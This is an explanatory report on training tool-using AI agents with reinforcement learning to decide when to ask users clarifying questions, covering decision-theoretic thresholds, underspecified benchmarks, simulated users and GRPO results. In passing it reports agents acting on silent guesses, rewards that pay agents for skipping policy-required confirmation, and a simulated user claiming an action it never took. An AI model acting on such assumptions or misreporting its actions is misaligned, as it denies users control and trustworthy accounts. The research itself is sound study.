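# Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Using Agents That Can Ask the User

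## What it means to give an agent a question as one of its actions

An AI agent is a language model that calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished a task. Its tools let it read and edit files, search the web, run programs or change a booking. Developers can add a tool that sends the user a question and returns the reply. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, can then teach the agent when a question is worth the user's time.

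Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that date parsing is broken and asks for a fix, without saying which dates fail or what the correct output would be. The agent can read the code and run the tests. It can then write a patch for the most likely meaning of the request, or it can ask the developer to clarify.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case much like this one. An agent tried several times to reproduce a vaguely described bug, failed each time, asked the user a question, and then wrote the correct fix. The user was simulated by a second language model, which answered from the full bug report. Without any way to ask, a 36-billion-parameter model's score for naming the functions that needed editing fell from 64.50 out of 100 with precise reports to 44.11 with vague ones.

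### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the coding agent Claude Code, describes a short session in which the user wants failing tests fixed. The model first calls a tool that runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and runs the tests again. All three pass. Finally, it writes a message that contains no tool call, which ends the loop.

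The tools in that guide include AskUserQuestion, alongside others for files, searches and shell commands. Each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and Anthropic's software pauses the agent until the answers arrive. The model then reads the reply as it would read test output, and takes its next step. Research papers usually name such a tool ask_user or ask_human; this report uses the general term "ask action".

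Claude Code asks the user an information question when it needs a fact or preference, such as which database a new project should use. It makes a permission request when it needs the user's authority to take a particular action, such as deleting files. An agent may need permission even when it is certain what the user wants. The calculations below concern information questions.

An agent that can ask questions during a task can ask about gaps that a form at the start would miss. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), most gaps come to light only after the work has begun. The benchmark has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five blockers, which are specific gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that the agent cannot settle without the user. For example, one task was to count "quick pit stops", but no document defined how short a stop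 must be to count as quick. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database as it worked, but only 11% when it had just the task description and the ask action.

In reinforcement learning, a rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the final result. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and reads from. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. In a language model, the model's parameters determine the policy. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did, and an outcome reward scores only whether the task succeeded at the end. Training changes the parameters to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable.

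### A context that only the user holds

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, write the problem down as follows. Each rollout has a hidden context c, which stands for what the user knows or prefers and the agent cannot observe. At step t the agent has a history

h_t = (s_1, a_1, …, s_t)

of the states it has observed and the actions it has taken. The policy π(a_t | h_t) picks the next action from that history alone. The hidden context nevertheless affects both what happens next and what reward the agent earns, so the same patch can succeed for one user and fail for another. In the date-parsing case, c is the developer's knowledge of which dates fail and what the output ought to be.

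The agent's action set has two parts, A = A_u ∪ A_e. Actions in A_e use tools or other systems without involving the user. Actions in A_u need something from the user, and include both asking a question and handing over a draft answer to check. For a rollout τ, Yao and colleagues write the total reward as R(τ) and the number of user-involved actions as U(τ). The agent should make R(τ) large and keep U(τ) small, but these aims often conflict.

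*CoVe* (2026) formalizes the problem differently, placing the user's hidden intent and the state of the environment together in one unobserved state and splitting the actions into tool calls and replies to the user. Yao and colleagues hold the context c fixed for the whole rollout, so an answer the agent obtains at step 3 is still valid at step 30. *CoVe* allows the user's intent to change during the rollout, so the same answer may be out of date by then.

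A task is underspecified when the request omits or is unclear about something the agent needs. The agent can sometimes complete the task anyway, because the missing fact may be in a file it could open.

### Guess, ask or look it up

Suppose the agent's best guess about the broken dates is right 60% of the time, and an answer from the developer would raise its chance of success to 90%. (The developer may misremember, and the patch may fail for other reasons.) Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let q be the burden of a question on the user's time, effort and concentration, measured in the same units. Guessing has an expected value of 0.6 and asking has an expected value of 0.9 − q, so asking is better only when q is below 0.3.

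*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, taken from 1960s decision theory. Let b be the agent's belief about what the user wants, and V(b) the expected value of the best action under that belief. Each possible answer y to a question would leave the agent with a new belief b_y. The value of the question is the average of V(b_y) over the possible answers, minus V(b). The agent should ask when this value exceeds q, and otherwise act. In the example the two quantities are 0.9 and 0.6.

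As a third option, the agent can search the project's old issues and documentation, for a penalty of 0.05. Half the time it finds the missing fact, which gives it the same 90% chance of success as an answer from the developer. Otherwise, it must guess or ask. The table shows the value of each course of action under three different penalties for asking a question.

| Course of action | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 |
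|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ask at once | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Look it up; guess if nothing turns up | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Look it up; ask if nothing turns up | 0.825 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

When the penalty for a question is below 0.1, the agent should ask immediately, because searching first isn't worthwhile. Between 0.1 and 0.3, it should search first and ask only if the search fails, which halves the number of questions. Above 0.3, it should search and then guess. Guessing immediately is never the best choice here, though it looked reasonable when the only alternative was a question with a high penalty.

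Looking things up also takes time, and *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) treats it as a decision. The paper penalizes delay by multiplying the reward by a factor γ below 1. An agent should then retrieve a document when p_ret · γ ≥ p_da, where p_ret is its chance of answering correctly with the document and p_da is its chance without it. In one task, a coding agent must load a data file whose format it does not know. It can test which character separates the columns, or guess from the file's name and write the code.

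When only the user knows a fact, further searching is wasted effort. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) let web-search agents search, ask or answer, and planted ambiguities that a clue from a simulated user would resolve. Averaged over nine models, agents got past 56.5% of the ambiguous steps when they guessed directly, 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed, and 93.4% when they searched and then asked. The agents chose their own course, so they may have searched more on harder steps, which could explain the small difference between the two kinds of guessing. The advantage of asking is much larger and appears in all nine models.

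In *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), agents could search, question a simulated user, or answer. Raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 increased accuracy from 14% to 20%, while forcing the agent to question the user before answering increased it to 40%. So the agents were able to use the user's answers, but when given the choice, they mostly failed to ask.

The 0.3 threshold rises with the reward for success and the harm from failure. Dong and colleagues awarded 1 point for a correct guess in an animal-guessing game and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. If a question raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% in both tasks, it is worth 0.3 points in the game and 3 in the diagnosis. With a half-point penalty for asking, the agent should therefore ask in the diagnosis task but not in the game. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80% confident" doesn't account for this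 difference. When success is worth 1 point and failure does additional damage L, the threshold becomes 0.3 × (1 + L).

The answer must also be able to change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a task about blending ingredients for candy. An out-of-date price for glucose syrup made the best possible profit look like $3,250 when it was $2,800. The best blend was the same at either price, so learning the true price could not improve the plan, and the question had no value. The price of maltose did change the best blend. Tang and colleagues compute the value of knowing a fact exactly, by finding the plan whose worse case is least bad when the agent does not know whether the fact holds. The value is zero if one plan is best either way.

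The value of asking also depends on whether the user can correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) let the simulated user correct the agent after it had acted, and found that asking first then often brought no benefit. The same numbers show why, if we suppose that the user can correct a failure once, with a penalty of 0.1, and that a correction helps as much as an answer would have. Guessing is now worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.92, and asking is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1) − q = 0.98 − q. Asking is therefore better only when q is below 0.06, where the threshold was 0.3 before. This reasoning applies only when the mistake can be corrected, as it can in a draft paragraph but not after deleting a database.

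This calculation makes the strong assumption that the agent knows its guess is right 60% of the time. Ding and colleagues had a model state its confidence in answers to factual questions. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical correction fitted on separate data reduced the error to 0.029. Without such a correction, an agent can do the arithmetic correctly and still make the wrong decision about whether to ask.

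The rule works when the estimates are reasonable. When Dong and colleagues had language models do the calculation before each step, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Such methods take extra computation to work through possible answers each time the agent is used. Reinforcement learning aims to produce a policy that makes the right choice without doing the calculation.

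### Why fully specified tasks give no practice

Most standard agent tasks leave nothing to ask about. As Sun and colleagues point out, the task writers deliberately made the instructions precise and self-contained, so that an agent could solve the task from the request alone. This is sensible for measuring programming skill, but it gives every question a value of zero, because an answer doesn't change the agent's chance of success. If asking carries any penalty, the best policy is never to ask. An agent trained on thousands of such tasks can therefore learn a great deal about code without learning when to interrupt the user.

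Underspecified tasks only partly solve this. Trinh and colleagues observe that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asks about it. In the example above, six in ten guesses get full marks. Asking still scores higher on average, 0.9 against 0.6, but the difference shows only across many attempts at the same task. Training methods such as GRPO, which compares several rollouts of one task, depend on that difference.

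Test results fit this account. Deng and colleagues compared models released over 15 months, the newest in 2025, and found that accuracy on a benchmark of complete search queries rose about sevenfold, while accuracy on their own ambiguous queries stayed between roughly 6% and 14%. Trinh and colleagues tested later models in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when it was given all the missing information, but 39.3% when it had to ask for it. In the same comparison on the programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84.7% to 5.3%.

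Tang and colleagues still found this gap in November 2026. When facts were missing, the first plans of four leading models were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the models had every fact from the start. These benchmarks' designers chose tasks that an agent can hardly solve without asking, so the size of the drop in performance does not indicate how often agents fail on ordinary requests.

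### Silent guessing and needless asking

An agent can misjudge when to ask in two ways. It can guess silently, filling a gap with an assumption without telling the user. It can also ask needlessly, when it could have found the answer itself or when the answer would not change what it does.

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a small example of the first. A user wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but did not name the company. The agent assumed Apple and added it. When the user later named Zeta Corp, the agent added that too, but left Apple on the list even though the user had not asked for it.

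An agent that guesses can still tell the user what it is assuming. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of agent behavior on everyday tasks, separates agents that proceed on a stated assumption from agents that treat the assumption as established fact. It has another category for agents that ask and keep working while they wait. Stating an assumption at least lets the user correct it, which matters when corrections are easy to make.

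Needless questions waste the user's attention. Trinh and colleagues remark that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. An agent can also ask needlessly by asking about the wrong things. Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar-sounding facts that do not. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that did not, which is only slightly better than asking without regard to the plan.

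Both failures appear in Tao and colleagues' search experiments, each in a different model. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of them moved the search forward. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, and 60.7% of its questions did. A reward that simply encouraged questions would probably help Qwen3.6-Max but make MiniMax-M2.7 more tiresome to use.

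## How tasks and simulated users are built

Developers usually make underspecified tasks from existing, fully specified ones. They take a task with a known correct result, remove or blur part of the request, and give the missing details to a simulated user. They then add the ask action to the agent's tools and keep the original success check, which still covers everything the user wanted, including details the request no longer makes clear.

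A language model plays the user because training takes more conversations than people could reasonably hold. In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 165 customer-service tasks. They ran eight rollouts per task on each of 25 passes through the set, or about 33,000 conversations.

### Removing information from a finished task

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, describe a procedure that works on many kinds of task. A language model splits the request into pieces of information and rates each piece from 0 to 1 on two scales. Criticality is how likely the task is to fail without the piece, and guessability is how easily an agent could infer it. The best pieces to remove have a high value of

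priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The procedure can delete a piece, replace it with a vague phrase such as "the file", or substitute a generic one such as "appropriate format". Pu and colleagues applied it to office work, programming and general tool use, and published 285 altered tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tool-use tasks within three attempts, but only 38.7% of those with two pieces missing. Adding an ask action raised the second figure by 41.9 percentage points.

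The two ratings are a model's estimates, so Pu and colleagues also ran agents several times on each altered task and sorted the tasks by outcome. They called a task outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded and others ended differently, and benign if every attempt succeeded, since the agents could evidently infer the missing piece.

Some alterations produce a different task instead of an incomplete one. For example, removing the age range from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users. An agent would have no reason to ask about it, yet would fail the original check. Pu and colleagues discarded such cases. Of 233 candidates made from 13 office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign, and 18 had become new tasks.

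Making a fact vague can affect an agent differently from deleting it. Pu and colleagues observed that vague wording often leads an agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may be easier to notice. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 fully specified tasks with versions whose goals, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did, but nobody answered the agents' questions in those tests. An agent has a fair chance of guessing correctly when an ambiguous request has only a few possible readings. When a fact is missing, the agent may have no good guess but be more likely to ask.

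The original check must also cover everything the developers removed. When Huang and colleagues blurred or deleted constraints, such as a ban on opening protected files, agents' task completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. A check that covered only task completion would have missed nearly all of the drop in compliance. Used as a reward, it would have given agents almost no incentive to ask about constraints.

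### Customer service in τ-bench

Zhao and colleagues trained on tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The agent works for an online shop or an airline. It has a written company policy to follow, and tools that read and change the company's database. The shop's database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The simulated user has an instruction that the agent cannot see, and the user cannot see the agent's tool calls. The conversation continues until the user ends it.

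One instruction has the simulated user play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to learn her preference. The correct result is a single change to the database, the return of the water bottle. The agent's messages must also contain 54.04 and 41.64.

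The reward for a rollout is

r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second is 1 if the agent told the user everything it had to. The agent can reach this result through any conversation. In their own training, Zhao and colleagues dropped the second factor because they found that it hindered the agent from learning to use the tools correctly.

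This reward does not penalize some policy violations. Yao, Shinn and colleagues note that an agent could return the bottle without getting the explicit confirmation the policy requires and still score 1. The reward therefore gives an agent a reason to ask Mei Davis what she wants, but little reason to get her permission.

Comparing databases is fair only if the private instruction leads to exactly one outcome, so the simulated user needs complete information even when the agent's is incomplete. If the instruction does not name a payment method, for example, the user may choose a different card each time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues therefore wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the conversation, fixed any gap they found, and repeated. They also ran each shop task at least 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. Even so, 4 of the 40 failures they examined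 came from a typo or ambiguity in the user's instruction.

Because the user's wording varies between runs, repeating a task shows whether an agent can handle the same problem in different conversations. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%.

### A user who can also act

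In τ-bench, the user can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone-support tasks in which the user also has tools. Of these, 15 read the state of a simulated phone and 15 change it. For example, the agent can enable roaming on the user's account, but only the user can turn off airplane mode.

The agent may need a fact that the user has not yet looked up, so it may have to ask the user to check the phone's status bar. The user's reply then depends on the state of the simulated phone. The agent must also guide the user through the repair.

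Barres and colleagues assemble these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, fix it, and test whether it is gone. For example, one function turns airplane mode on, another turns it off, and a third checks that the phone is connected. A program combined such faults into 2,285 tasks and verified that each task passed its tests once every fix was applied and not before. Barres and colleagues selected 114 of these tasks.

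Having to work through a user made the tasks much harder for 2025 models. When GPT-4.1 controlled the user's tools as well as its own, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher than when it had to guide the user. For o4-mini, the difference was 25 points.

Barres and colleagues also argue that tools make the simulated user more reliable. Human reviewers found user errors in 16% of phone-support conversations, compared with 40% for the shop and 47% for the airline. However, when Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested seven models as the simulated user in *UserProxyBench*, between 22% and 75% of phone-support conversations contained at least one violation of the user's instructions, depending on the model. One simulated user said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool to do so. The most common violation across all the tasks was giving information before the agent asked for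 it, which a phone tool cannot prevent.

### A systematic method in AppWorld-UL

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, built their tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps for things like shopping, email and music. They write a task as

T = (I, S₀, E, K),

where I is the instruction, S₀ the starting state of the apps, E the check of the result, and K the knowledge that only the user has. K is empty in an ordinary task. Chen and colleagues alter the instruction, the starting state or the check so that the agent needs something from K. They do this in three ways.

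| Type of task | What makes a question necessary | Example | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Several actions fit the request | The user wants to send "the" workout note but has two | Which note to send |
| Infeasible | The agent cannot do what the request says | The email address for forwarding a message does not exist | The correct address |
| Confirmation-requiring | The user wants to be consulted under certain conditions | A brother's payment does not match the price of the items he asked for | He forgot to mention a paper shredder |

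In the published confirmation tasks, the instruction specifies when the agent should check with the user. These tasks therefore test whether the agent notices that the specified condition holds, not whether it would recognize a risky action without being told.

The user's knowledge is a fixed set of question-and-answer pairs. When the agent sends a question, the model playing the user checks whether the question matches a stored pair. If so, it gives the stored answer in natural language. Otherwise it tells the agent to decide for itself, ask something different or give more details. The stored answers can include human mistakes. In one task, the user asks to return the last 32 orders, then corrects this to 4 when the agent points out that there are fewer than 32.

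Of the benchmark's 516 tasks, 306 need one type of interaction and 210 combine two or three. Chen and colleagues made the alterations by hand, and each took about six hours to design, implement and verify.

### One task from request to reward

In the workout task, a friend named Chad has emailed the user some questions about exercise. The user has drafted a reply and tells the agent to attach a saved workout note and send it. The request is ambiguous because Chen and colleagues put two workout notes in the account, one about a workout plan and one about workout motivation. The only pair they stored in the user's knowledge set is the question of which note to attach and its answer, the one about motivation.

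A successful agent finds the draft, searches the notes and finds both notes. It cannot tell from reading them which one the user meant, so it asks. The simulated user matches the question to the stored pair and names the motivation note. The agent exports that note, attaches it and sends the email. A program then compares the apps' databases before and after to check that the right note went to Chad and nothing else changed.

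Chen and colleagues' main score also requires the agent to have asked every question in the knowledge set. The table compares the two scores on different rollouts of this task.

| What the agent does | Final result only | Final result and required question |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which note, then sends the right one | 1 | 1 |
| Guesses and sends the right one | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses and sends the wrong one | 0 | 0 |
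| Asks which note, then sends the wrong one | 0 | 0 |
| Asks which note and three needless questions, then sends the right one | 1 | 1 |

If a developer used the first score as the reward, an agent that picked a note at random would earn half a point on average. The second score gives no credit for a lucky guess. Neither score deducts points for needless questions. Chen and colleagues chose not to include a penalty because an agent might ask a sensible question that isn't on the stored list.

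Claude Opus 4.7 did best under the stricter score, passing 48.6% of all tasks and 35.7% of those that combined several types. It did worse on underspecified tasks (50.0%) than on infeasible ones (61.8%) or those requiring confirmation (60.8%). GPT-5.5 passed 41.8% overall. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

Most of the difficulty came from having to ask. When GPT-5.5 had all the user's answers from the start, it completed 78.1% of the tasks, fairly close to its 85.3% on the original AppWorld tasks. When the simulated user refused to answer anything, it completed 12.8%. These three figures count only the final result, whereas the 41.8% also requires the right questions, so part of the gap between 41.8% and 78.1% may come from runs that guessed correctly without asking the right questions. On the underspecified tasks, GPT-5.5 still succeeded 24.5% of the time without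 any answers.

### Free-form and constrained users

The simulated user in τ-bench has a description of a person and a goal, and improvises the conversation. The one in AppWorld-UL is limited to its stored answers. Trinh and colleagues use a stricter version, which returns either a stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". The simulated users in Sun and colleagues' UserVille and the coding benchmark Ambig-SWE fall between these extremes and answer from the complete original request. A developer can also hide part of an answer to imitate someone who knows only some of what the agent needs.

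A free-form simulated user can raise a second request, object to a proposal or respond to an unexpected question, but it only partly resembles a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were generally more cooperative and gave more information up front. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. The participants were acting out written instructions, so customers with real problems may behave differently from both groups.

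Simulated users also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent succeeded in 50.6% of shop tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulation results also reflected the second group's experience less accurately.

A constrained user is unrealistic in a different way, because it rejects reasonable questions that its designers did not anticipate, but its behavior is easier to repeat. With free-form users, Seshadri and colleagues found that one agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models played the user. Jain and Sandhu found a range of 64.4% to 79.6% across seven models. With the constrained user in AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5's score ranged only from 39.2% to 44.5%. This narrower range is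 consistent with limited replies making results more stable, but Chen and colleagues tried only three models, all from OpenAI, so the comparison is loose.

Limiting the simulated user's replies also makes it easier to tell whether the agent or the simulated user caused a failure. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated user made the task impossible in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline conversations. An agent training on those conversations would have received a reward of 0 whatever it did. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 replies from their constrained simulated user and judged 4 of them wrong.

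Jain and Sandhu found that the simulated user also broke its instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations. One phone-support user, for example, began by giving a name and phone number before the agent asked for either. Giving information too early hardly changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations where it happened, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average.

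This matters more in training than in testing, because an agent that talks to such a user can earn the full reward without asking, and reinforcement learning will strengthen whatever it did instead. Jain and Sandhu did not train agents to measure this effect, but it is still a good reason to prefer a constrained user when the aim is to teach an agent to ask about known gaps.

Constraining the simulated user does not fix a reward that measures the wrong thing. When Zhou and colleagues asked their participants about the outcome, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

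### Checks on the finished tasks

Before using a task, its designers should confirm that agents fail without the missing fact and succeed with it. Trinh and colleagues accepted a task only if their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed close to 90% of the time with all the answers. A task that is too hard would meet the first requirement but not the second. Chen and colleagues instead run a program written to solve the task, with the stored answers inserted where the agent would ask. If the program passes the final check, the task is solvable.

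The agent must also be unable to find the fact by searching. Deleting a sentence from the request doesn't hide the fact if it also appears in a file or an error message. Huang and colleagues' procedure therefore compares the tools' names, descriptions, outputs and error messages in the full and altered versions. It also keeps the change record outside the agent's workspace. Trinh and colleagues add that there must be too many possible answers for the agent to guess.

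Finally, the set needs tasks in which the agent should not ask. If every task had a gap, an agent could do well by asking every time. Huang and colleagues keep a fully specified version of each task, and about a quarter of Pu and colleagues' 285 tasks are benign. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to buy a coffee maker, and the suitable products are cheap enough that it doesn't need to confirm the purchase.

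Requiring agents to fail without the fact excludes tasks in which a guess often works. An agent trained only on the remaining tasks would get no practice with close decisions between asking and guessing, such as the date-parsing repair where its guess was right 60% of the time. The 94 divergent tasks in Pu and colleagues' set can provide that practice, because agents sometimes succeed at them without the missing information.

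## Learning to ask from task success alone

The simplest way to train an agent on underspecified tasks is to use the result of the final check, 1 or 0, as the whole reward. Nobody shows the agent when to ask. If asking helps it succeed, rollouts with questions will score higher on average, and training should make the agent ask more often.

### How GRPO compares rollouts

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. The usual method before it trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict each attempt's score, then compared the actual score with the prediction. GRPO instead runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each attempt's score with the group's average, so it needs no second model.

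For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1, …, r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. If A_i is positive, training makes every token (roughly, every word) that the agent wrote in that rollout more probable. If it is negative, training makes them all less probable. A larger advantage has a stronger effect, up to a limit on how far one update can move the policy.

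Suppose an agent attempts the vague date-parsing task eight times. It asks the developer a question in three rollouts, and two of these succeed. It does not ask in the other five, and one of these succeeds. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. A success therefore has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and a failure has −0.375/0.484 ≈ −0.77.

| What happened | Rollouts | Advantage of each |
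|---|---|---|
| Asked and succeeded | 2 | +1.29 |
| Asked and failed | 1 | −0.77 |
| Guessed and succeeded | 1 | +1.29 |
| Guessed and failed | 4 | −0.77 |

The three asking rollouts average about +0.60 and the other five about −0.36, so on balance, training on this group makes asking more likely. However, the one lucky guess gets the same reinforcement as each success that followed a question.

Guessing can do better than asking in a single group of rollouts, even when asking works better on average. The agent in the earlier example succeeds 60% of the time when it guesses and 90% when it asks. If it asks in four of its eight rollouts, the guessing rollouts will succeed more often than the asking ones in about 6% of groups, and equally often in another 20%.

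### Groups that give no signal about asking

GRPO can only compare things the agent did. If the agent doesn't ask in any of the eight rollouts, some may still succeed and others fail, but only because some guesses were luckier or some patches better written. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so their effects on the shared decision not to ask cancel out. An agent that asks in 1% of its rollouts will produce a group of eight without a question 92% of the time, compared with 17% for an agent that asks in 20% of them.

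Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about financial tables. The model could first ask a simulated user for clarification, but had no other tools. It hardly asked before training, and after supervised training it didn't ask on any of the test questions. After GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone, it asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous ones. Adding a bonus for asking when the question was labeled ambiguous raised this to 76.3%, so the model could ask far more often. Only 16% of the questions in the dataset were ambiguous, which gave it few chances to discover that asking helps.

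Outcome reward can also make an agent stop doing something it already does. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a system trained on the correctness of its final answers stopped using its search tool. Between training steps 300 and 400, the share of runs without a search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. The system had not resumed searching by step 500. The experiment does not isolate the cause, and it concerns searches rather than questions, but an agent that stopped asking questions would have the same difficulty starting again.

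The opposite problem arises when every rollout succeeds. All the advantages are zero, so a rollout with three needless questions is treated the same as one with none. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO, discards groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and samples others to replace them. This makes training more efficient but doesn't discourage needless questions. In a group with both successes and failures, training reinforces a needless question whenever its rollout succeeds, regardless of whether the user takes a second or an hour to answer it. The only restraint is the limit on a rollout's length, since an agent that runs out of turns fails.

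Early in training, small models attempting long tasks often fail every rollout in a group. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted the groups whose rollouts all had the same outcome. For two small models, these made up 31–42% of groups on two sets of shorter interactive tasks, and 76% and 81% on τ²-bench. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, solved 7.5% of τ²-bench's airline tasks before training. At that rate, all five rollouts in a group would fail about 68% of the time.

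For this reason, developers often start with a supervised stage in which the model learns to imitate finished conversations. Its groups can then include some questions and some successes when reinforcement learning begins.

### MUA-RL

Zhao and colleagues followed this two-stage approach in MUA-RL, the customer-service training described earlier. They used the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3, with extended reasoning turned off.

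The supervised stage used about 2,000 conversations from nine scenarios. In five scenarios, language models played the agent, the user and the tools, and the model playing the tools used a small invented database. In the other four, the agent called real software services. Human experts and another language model filtered out invalid conversations.

In the reinforcement learning stage, GPT-4o played the customer, replying live to the agent. Zhao and colleagues rewarded the agent only for completing the task, arguing that extra rewards for correctly formatted or successful tool calls would discourage it from experimenting and give it something to exploit. They excluded the customer's messages and the tools' output from the training calculation so that the agent learned only from its own words and actions.

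To find out what each stage contributed, they trained the 32B model with each stage alone and with both. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved on τ²-bench and on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use. The last column gives results for the part of BFCL in which a request leaves out a parameter that a tool needs.

| Training | Shop | Airline | Phone support | BFCL, all | BFCL, missing parameter |
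|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| Supervised only | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 26.0 | 28.5 |
| Reinforcement only | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 30.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped most on the shop and airline tasks, which resemble those the agent practiced on. The agent's training included no phone-support tasks, and on those it gained only 3.5 points from the full procedure. The smaller models gained about as much, with the 14B model rising from 29.9% to 33.4% and the 8B model from 19.1% to 21.8%. The supervised stage alone made all three models worse at phone support, but reinforcement learning more than made up the loss.

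Of these results, the missing-parameter column comes closest to testing whether a model notices that information is missing. Reinforcement learning alone left the 32B model's score at 20.0%, while the supervised stage alone raised it by 8.5 points. Rewarding success on customer-service tasks therefore did not teach this model to handle missing parameters elsewhere. Reinforcement learning after the supervised stage added a further 1.5 points for the 32B model and 3.5 for the 14B model, but lowered the 8B model's score by 1.5.

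On ACEBench Agent, another test of tool use, both stages together raised the 32B model from 72.5% to 82.5%, the 14B model from 60.0% to 78.3%, and the 8B model from 39.2% to 53.3%.

The gains on the original τ-bench were larger. The 32B model went from 47.6% to 72.6% on the shop tasks and from 18.5% to 46.5% on the airline tasks. However, Zhao and colleagues trained on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the same numbers as in its standard test sets, so the agent had probably already practiced some of the tasks it was tested on. τ²-bench changed the tools, policies and checks for both businesses, but only its phone-support tasks were entirely new to the agent.

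During training, the average rollout grew longer, then settled at 21 to 23 turns, while the agent's individual responses stayed about the same length. The agent also transferred fewer customers to human staff. The number of tasks where all eight rollouts succeeded grew, and the number where all eight failed fell. This is the desired result, but once all eight rollouts succeed, the task no longer provides any signal about needless questions.

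These results do not show how much of the improvement came from better questions, because better tool calls can also produce a correct database. Newer models also start with much higher scores. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) measured 63.8% on τ²-bench's airline tasks for Qwen3.5-4B before any further training, compared with 45.4% for the fully trained 32B model in MUA-RL.

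### UserRL

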